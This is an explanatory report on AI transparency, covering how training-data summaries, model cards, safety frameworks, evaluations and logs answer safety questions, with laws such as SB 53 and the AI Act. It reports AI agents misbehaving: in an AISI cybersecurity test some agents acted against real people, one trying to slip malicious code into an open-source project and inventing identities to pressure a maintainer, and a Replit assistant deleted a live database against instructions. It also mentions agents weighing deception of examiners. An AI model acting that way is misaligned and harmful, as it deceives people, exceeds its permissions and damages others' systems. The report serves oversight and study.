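# Which safety questions AI disclosures, model evaluations and logs can answer

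## The three levels of transparency, and when a record answers a question

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can find out how a developer built an AI system, what the system can do and what it has done. Regulators need this information to enforce rules, companies to decide what to buy, and investigators to work out what went wrong. The information comes at three levels of detail: statements about a model or developer as a whole, tests of one version of a model, and records of single outputs or runs. A record's granularity is the size of the unit it describes. Even an accurate record may not answer a safety question if its granularity is wrong for that question.

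### Models, agents and who runs them

An AI model is a program that has learned from data to make predictions, decisions or content. An AI system combines a model with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding tools, such as memory or a web browser, and code to connect them. These additions are usually called scaffolding, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

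Test results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one on two sets of tasks, and the specialised scaffold did better in 20 of 24 comparisons. They also encountered companies that replaced a model's weights (the numbers set during training) without notice while keeping the same address for customers. A test result applies to the version the tester ran, meaning one fixed set of weights, and the product name may not be enough to identify that version.

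The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as an airline that runs a customer service agent on a model it bought. The European Union's AI Act calls them the "provider" and the "deployer" and gives each its own duties.

### One record from each level

An aggregate disclosure is a published statement about a model or developer as a whole. One example is a safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and which protections it will add if a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report by the law firm Trowers. Training data summaries are also aggregate disclosures, as are model cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its purpose, training, test results and limits.

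A model evaluation tests one model version under stated conditions and usually produces a score or a rate. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AISI gave 71 cybersecurity puzzles to agents built on nine models. The headline figure from such an exercise is usually the average pass rate, the share of attempts in which the agent solved the puzzle.

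A log is the stored inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs of a system in use or under test. A transcript is the part of a log that covers one run of one agent, in order. AISI's exercise produced 6,390 samples, many with transcripts as long as a novel. A typical transcript contains the instruction, the agent's comments, each tool call and whatever the tool returned. It may also contain the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the chain of thought especially important because signs of intent often appear there before the agent acts.

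### What it takes to answer a question

A record answers a question only if different answers would have produced different records. A reader can test this by listing the possible answers and working out what record each would have produced. If two answers would have produced the same record, the reader cannot use it to choose between them.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its examiners but then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it. A file of final answers therefore can't show whether an agent considered deception. A transcript may show this, provided the model wrote its deliberation down.

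Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, build a formal theory on a similar idea. They treat transparency as a relation between a system, a role and the questions that a person in that role legitimately needs answered. They represent the system as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it, and a question as a set of alternative descriptions of that network. The system settles the question fully if it fits exactly one alternative, and partly if it rules out at least one. A question that presupposes something false has no answer to settle. For example, a job applicant might ask how much a CV counted towards a score when the scoring software never reads CVs.

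A role has two kinds of access, which are knowledge of how the system works in general and sight of the actual values in a running system or its logs. Brännström and colleagues compare the first to a manual in a drawer and the second to a wall of live gauges. A reader needs the manual to understand the gauges, but it does not contain their readings.

The theory was tried on a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviewed applicants by chat, scored their answers and ranked them. Software scored most applicants and human evaluators scored the rest, but the score sheet looked the same either way, so the recruiter could not tell which had scored a given applicant. This mattered because the human evaluators let earlier answers affect how they judged later ones, and the software did not.

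How the municipality used the tool would also affect what people could find out. If the tool only collected and filtered applications, recruiters could still judge whether each remaining candidate met the criteria. If its ranking decided who got an interview, recruiters could not judge this for anyone below the cut, because no person would have assessed those candidates. However, the tool's records would have let the human resources manager partly reconstruct past decisions, which was impossible under the old process because selection meetings left little beyond personal notes. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates people had scored.

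This is one case, the researchers assigned the verdicts themselves, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment. The theory also takes the list of legitimate questions as given. But it does seem right that the same disclosure can meet one reader's needs and not another's. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people in which 53% of those who build AI products thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. The survey measured satisfaction, so it does not show whose questions went unanswered. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 builders of multi-agent systems at one large technology company. The builders used "transparency" for a plain account of what a tool cannot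 do, for a view of its inner workings while debugging, and for audit logs.

An older distinction concerns what there is to know about a program, whoever is asking. In 2020 the philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separated three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
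- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. If cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, the algorithm and the code are still correct, so only knowledge of that run will reveal the fault. With a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, someone with all the weights could in principle trace every step of one classification and still not understand why the network classified the image correctly. A log provides run transparency, though usually only in part. Evaluations and disclosures do not correspond to Creel's other two forms, because a test score is evidence about behaviour and does not explain the algorithm.

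### Kinds of safety question

Most safety questions ask whether something can happen, how often it happens, why it happened, who is responsible, or whether somebody kept a promise. An incident at AISI in July 2026 raised nearly all of them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity test had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

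**Can the system do it?** One transcript of an agent doing a task is enough to show that it can do that sort of task. Showing that it cannot is much harder, because an agent that cannot do a task may leave the same transcripts as one that could but did not.

Working out how often an incident happens takes a count of runs as well as a count of incidents. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates need careful interpretation because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI does not estimate how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

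To explain **why** an agent misbehaved, an investigator needs to know what would have happened if something had been different, and a transcript covers only what did happen. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI also could not be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. On October 23, 2026, AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

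**Who is responsible?** The agent's actions are only part of the evidence. AISI chose to allow internet access, and nobody had told the agent to avoid deceiving people. An investigator also has to know who made those choices and what duties they had. Brännström and colleagues treat such questions as bundles of simpler ones. For example, a hiring manager might ask, "Can I take responsibility for this decision?" That question can be answered only as well as the least answerable question in its bundle.

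To check whether a developer kept a promise, an auditor needs the text of the promise and a record of what the developer then did. Almost any conduct fits a vague promise, such as one to take "appropriate" precautions, so hardly any record could show that the developer had broken it.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a company tests two agents on the same 100 office tasks, and each completes 95. The first agent refuses the remaining five, while the second deletes a database each time it fails.

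Both kinds of failure occur. In AISI's puzzle exercise, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and the pass rate counted each refusal as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Scoring rules often treat such failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues note that tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

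| Question | Score of 95% | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks did each agent complete? | Settled | Settled, if they include the grades |
| What happened in the five failures? | Open | Settled |
| Did an agent do damage in a task that it completed? | Open | Settled, if they cover every action |
| Could the refusing agent have done the tasks it refused? | Open | Open |
| Did the refusals follow the developer's stated policy? | Open | Open without the policy |

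A score that accounts for severity would help somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the breaches are. A language model reads each run and grades its worst breach as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). Their safety score is one minus the share of tasks with a breach times the average severity of those breaches. If refusing broke no rule, the refusing agent scores 1. If each deletion counts as high, the deleting agent scores 1 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.95. An agent with five trivial breaches would score 1 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.9875, only 0.0375 more than the agent that deleted five databases. Average severity alone separates these two agents clearly, at 0.25 and 1.0. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their measures also require someone to have kept the logs,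 since the final result of a task may not show which rules the agent broke along the way.

### Why a log does not replace a test or a disclosure

Logs can't answer every safety question on their own. Anyone can work out the score from a complete set of graded test transcripts by counting the passes, but the transcripts contain nothing about runs that never took place.

The refusing agent's transcripts don't show whether it could have done the five tasks. Finding out requires running them again with a version that does not refuse, or with different prompts and tools. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation, and it is part of evaluation. The transcripts also don't show that the agent would never delete a database. If the runs were independent, no deletions in 100 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. For the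 deleting agent, five deletions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%. Creel similarly points out that a person may easily follow one path through a program from input to output, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and still understand very little of the whole program.

Logs of ordinary use are also limited to what users asked the model to do. If a company uses a model to answer questions about refunds, its logs will not show whether the model could help to make a weapon.

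The log also usually leaves out what the developer promised, and some of the log is hard to interpret without it. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about cheating on tests, where the reader needs the full instructions and constraints an agent was working under to decide whether it cheated. If an agent deletes a database, the transcript shows the deletion. The reader would need the model card to find out whether the developer had warned customers to keep the agent away from live data, and the deployer's records of how it set up the agent to find out whether it ignored the warning.

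## Reading training summaries, model cards and safety frameworks

For years, developers chose whether to publish training data summaries, model cards and safety frameworks. California and the European Union now require some of these documents, and New York will start requiring some in January 2027.

| Law | Who has to publish | What they publish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | A summary of the training data | In force since January 2026 |
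| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | A training data summary on an official template | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | A report with each new model and, from companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
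| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

### Training data summaries

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary covers where the data came from, roughly how many data points there were, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how the developer cleaned them. Developers must also disclose whether the data include personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data (data generated by a model).

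*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators reduced what the bill required. An early version would have required "a description" of the data. After opponents objected that the bill was vague, hard to comply with and a threat to trade secrets, legislators replaced the description with a high-level summary. Later they let developers give general ranges instead of exact counts.

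The first filings were mostly brief. OpenAI said it uses publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, describing some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in federal court to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

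The EU's summaries are easier to compare because every provider must fill in the same template, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Providers give the size of their training data in broad ranges and name the large public datasets they used. They also list the web domains from which they took the most content, normally the top 10%. A newspaper may find its website on the list, but the list won't show whether the provider used a particular article.

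### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a document of only a page or two. Their examples covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. They wanted developers to report results separately for groups such as men and women or younger and older people, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group.

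System cards for today's largest models can run to more than a hundred pages. They typically report tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, whether it deceives its users, and how well its safeguards work. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new model above the threshold. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers may include all this in the system card. The EU also requires technical documentation, which providers give to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model, but need not publish.

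A reader should first check exactly which version the developer tested. Developers often test several versions before release, some with safeguards switched off. It also helps to know whether the developer announces changes it makes after release, since not every company does.

### Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Many developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's abilities pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it secures the model's weights against theft, and who in the company makes sure this happens. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why.

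The law also requires the developer to follow its framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that breaks these rules, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act will create similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state has already opened registration for large developers. Both laws set deadlines for reporting safety incidents.

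Neither law sets a maximum level of risk for developers. Two companies could publish very different thresholds and both comply, as long as each followed its own.

### How much disclosure each aim needs

People want information about training data for many reasons, and a summary is enough for only some of them. Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure:

- Level 1a is a description of the dataset, such as its size, its sources and whether it contains personal information.
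- Level 1b describes how the developer obtained the data, including licences, consent and the pay of the people who labelled them.
- Level 2a is membership access. Someone submits a document and learns whether it was in the training data.
- Level 2b is access to part of the data.
- Level 2c is access to all of it.

The first two levels give a reader statements about a whole dataset. A membership query is about a single document, so it can answer questions about an individual that even a long, honest summary can't.

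Shen and colleagues then work out the least disclosure that would serve each aim. These are some of their results:

| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Can anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a product that did not use personal data | Description of the data (1a) | Individual users cannot test this thoroughly |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness was in the data | Membership query (2a) | A person can see whether the model reveals the information, but cannot rule out that the developer used it |
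| Get assurance that the developer kept test questions out | Description of data processing (1a) | The model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
| Find out whether a particular test question was in the data | Membership query (2a) | Only with access to the training data, though test results may give hints |
| Judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample (2b) or all the data (2c) | Only if the developer really trained on the data it shows |
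| Choose a product whose data workers received fair pay | Description of how the developer obtained the data (1b) | Consumers cannot check this |

AB 2013 and the EU template require only descriptions of training data. Shen and colleagues call the difference between a policy's aims and the disclosures it mandates the "specification gap". Disclosing more data would not always close this gap. Suppose an auditor gets the whole dataset and finds that it underrepresents older people. The developer may have corrected for this during training by giving older people's data more weight, so the auditor would still have to test the model to find out whether it treats them worse.

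### When test questions leak into the training data

A model that trained on a test's questions may score well without having the knowledge or behaviour the test is meant to measure. This problem is often called train-test overlap. It can make a model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, or safer than it is in a test of safe behaviour.

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly, a score of 80%, and the developer states that it removed test questions from the training data. The developer could truthfully say this whether its filter caught every test question or missed 100 of them. A tester who could run a membership query on each question, to check whether it was in the training data, could exclude the leaked ones. If the model got all 100 leaked questions right, it answered 300 of the other 400 correctly, or 75%. That would be a better estimate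 of its ability, as long as the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

Even a membership query can miss a leaked question. It usually searches for matching strings of words, so it may not find a question that someone reworded or translated. Models can also reproduce word for word a passage that never appeared in their training data, by piecing it together from fragments, so a tester who sees a model recite a question can't be sure that the question was in the data.

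*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. Anyone comparing scores from two model cards therefore has to allow for an unknown amount of overlap in both.

### Finding out whether a model used personal data

A regulator can learn whether a developer used any personal data from a description alone, if it is clear. Google's filing under AB 2013 is not entirely clear: "Some of the datasets also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information." Because of the "and/or", the sentence would be true even if the datasets held only aggregate information, such as the number of customers who bought a product. OpenAI wrote that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, which implies that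 some remains but doesn't indicate how much.

A blogger who wants to know whether a developer used her blog can't find out from Google's sentence, which would be the same either way. She needs a membership query, a way to check whether specific material is in the training data, but Shen and colleagues found no policy that required developers to offer one. She could ask the model about herself instead. If it recited an unusual sentence from her blog, that would be good evidence that the data included her writing or a copy of it. She would learn very little if it recited nothing, because models retain material that they don't reveal when asked.

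Membership access is expensive to provide and can expose how a developer builds its models. Its results can also be ambiguous, for instance if many people share the woman's name or another website quoted her blog. A full search of the dataset might settle such cases, but it would expose everyone else's personal information to whoever ran it.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to compare what developers disclose about foundation models, the large, general models on which companies build products. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Thirty-four cover the data, labour and computing that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

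The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, a record for the Index, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used for training, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. Only some let outsiders test a model before release.

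Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall of 18 points does not show that the same companies disclosed 18 points less. In addition, every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part.

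Cases where a company stopped publishing something are better evidence of decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computing and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although its score was still among the three highest.

A high score does not mean that a model is safe. One indicator is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, so a company can earn that point by publishing a reckless one. Another concerns incidents of misuse, and a company that reports many can earn the point, while one that had few but did not report them cannot. All points carry equal weight, so disclosing how much water a training run used counts as much as disclosing the results of a risk assessment.

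The individual indicators are more useful than the total for someone with a safety question, because a total such as IBM's 95 doesn't show which indicators the developer met. An auditor who wants to repeat a developer's risk tests can look up whether it released the code and prompts. A deployer can check whether the developer has a change log.

### Promises and responsibility

The promises an auditor can check are usually in a safety framework or another company-wide document. For example, a developer might publish a commitment to test before release whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and to block such requests if it can. An auditor can then compare the test date with the release date and check that any required block was in place.

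SB 53 gives large developers much freedom in how precisely they word such commitments. A developer that promised only to "manage biological risks responsibly" could defend almost any testing schedule.

Disclosures also help settle who was responsible for an incident. Suppose an airline's AI customer service agent gives one passenger's travel details to another. If the developer had warned deployers about this risk and recommended a safeguard, the airline may bear more of the responsibility. The developer may bear more if it had advertised the model as safe for use with customer records.

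The warning has to predate the incident, so the investigator needs a dated copy of the document. Several of the Index's indicators cover such documents, including guidance on responsible use, lists of permitted and prohibited uses, and safeguards that the developer recommends to others. Responsibility inside the developer is harder to trace. The Index also covers how the developer organises the employees who build and release the model, and whether any body reviews a model before release.

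### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Some safety questions are about trends across a company or industry, such as whether AI is improving faster than before. Answering that question requires measuring a series of models in the same way, and often only the developer has those measurements.

OpenAI published such a series on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist released the company's measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can tell from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

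Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. In symbols, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

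loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower value is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the three models assigned the right token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

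METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the series two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the series covers 13 models, all measured on the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the models' training data. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

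One possible cause of the steep fall is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the timing fits a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI was largely catching up. On this view, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

The figures give this explanation some support. Most of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. We would expect a backlog to produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop, but faster research could produce the same pattern. Later models might show which explanation is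 right, because the fall should slow down once a backlog is gone. It would also help to know how much computing each model used, which Raschka would have liked to see on the same chart.

There are some doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the body of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one model divides a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 900. If another model predicts the text equally well but divides it into 900 longer tokens, its average loss is 1.0, so it looks worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart may understate progress before 2026, which would make the acceleration look sharper than it was.

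### Why loss does not measure capability

Even a perfect record of loss would omit much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not reflect this stage.

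OpenAI's models show how large the omission can be. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's post, reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. These models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

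This matters because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan thinks a model's loss gives a rough minimum for what it can do, and that developers can add much more capability afterwards. He suggests a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

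A developer could also manipulate a model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to words containing a Z, so each of those words in the test text would add a lot to its loss and make the model look weak. They still think a limit on loss is worth having, though less good than some alternatives.

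The pattern of acceleration also depends on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes did not show the break that appears in OpenAI's losses. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they turn additional written output into better answers, but they had reviewed this idea less thoroughly than METR's usual reports.

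Readers also can't rank the two companies by their losses, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. They can compare only the shapes of the curves. To answer a question about one model, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack, they need a test of that model.

### Anthropic's statement about its training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers usually keep it secret, so outsiders estimate it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that such estimates had typically been too high for its models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

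A company's compute spending can grow much faster than any single training run, because the company also needs compute to serve its customers and run experiments. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is about 90 times as much at an annual rate. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much any one training run grew.

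OpenAI published a figure for each of its models. Anthropic gave an upper limit for "most" of its models in one year, without listing them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this limit includes reinforcement learning and other later training. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's statement therefore corrects the general picture but doesn't establish how much compute any particular Claude model used.

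SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's Claude models would have fallen outside its requirement for a report with each new model. McCandlish warned that a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and said it had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would have the same weakness, because developers may be able to build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

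There is some reason to believe Anthropic here, because the disclosure gives information to competitors and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most others. But the statement also makes Anthropic look unusually efficient. Outsiders can't settle the matter with the figures Anthropic has published. They would need the compute figure for each model and access to the records behind it.

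### Are these documents only symbolic?

Some critics argue that disclosures make developers look accountable but change very little. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three AB 2013 filings they examined was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train models. Few consumers would read a longer filing, and those who did might find that every good model used similar data, leaving them no good alternative.

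Companies can also comply in ways that make a disclosure less informative. After the US required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring sesame too often than for leaving it out. Google similarly warns in its filing that datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material, which would be true of almost any large dataset.

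The usual reply is that others can use a published statement against its author. A rival might sue over a statement it considers false, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it accused Coca-Cola of misleading customers about how much pomegranate was in a drink. The US Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2014, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can act against a large developer that misrepresents its compliance with its own framework.

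This reply works only for statements that could turn out to be false, such as a dated table of losses or a promise to run a named test before release. OpenAI's list of data sources under AB 2013 is so general that it is hard to think of a discovery that would contradict it. The critics seem right to me about filings like that.

The threat of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. If a developer admits to using particular books, their authors can use the admission as evidence in a copyright claim. Developers risk less by writing a poor summary, because the California law that would probably apply sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation and enforcement is weak.

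xAI's lawsuit presents a different objection. The company calls AB 2013 a roadmap for its competitors and also argues that the law doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit. Both could be true of a detailed disclosure, since engineers at a rival company would understand a list of datasets better than most customers would. But the filings that OpenAI and Google posted contain hardly anything that a competitor could copy. If filings like those are enough to comply, the law threatens trade secrets much less than xAI fears, and it also gives the public much less than its supporters hoped for.

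## Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability

Training data and loss figures give only weak evidence of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. Most customers never ask it to try, so logs of their use don't show whether it can. Finding out requires a model evaluation, in which someone gives the model the task under known conditions.

Two tests from 2026 illustrate the steps. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 hacking challenges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's model Beam or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to help them plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon.

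### The threat and the threshold

The tester first decides who might do what harm with the model's help. Helping a novice make a known weapon is a different threat from helping an expert invent a new one, and a test for one may reveal little about the other. Many developers then set a capability threshold for that threat in their safety framework.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

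Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led it to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it may therefore be wrong about Opus 5.5.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, a term from its safety framework. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a developer that adds protections at that point doesn't have to wait for proof of danger.

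A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions of Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research. Progress has no agreed unit, so people can disagree about whether it has doubled. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. In early November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, read the public version of METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

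### The tasks

Tests of knowledge cost the least to run. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes question-and-answer tests, on subjects such as cryptography and malware, from exercises in which the model has to carry out an attack. These exercises are much better evidence that a model can create attacks that would impress a skilled hacker.

In FrontierCyber, Irregular gives the model a goal, such as gaining control of a program, and a current off-the-shelf product to attack. Nobody has planted a flaw in the product, so some challenges require the model to find a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. Success is therefore impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because the tester can't be sure that the product has a flaw anyone could find.

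Biological tests have to be less realistic, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Reflection asked its participants only for a written plan, which nobody carried out. Graders checked each plan against a list of 14 things it should contain to succeed in a laboratory.

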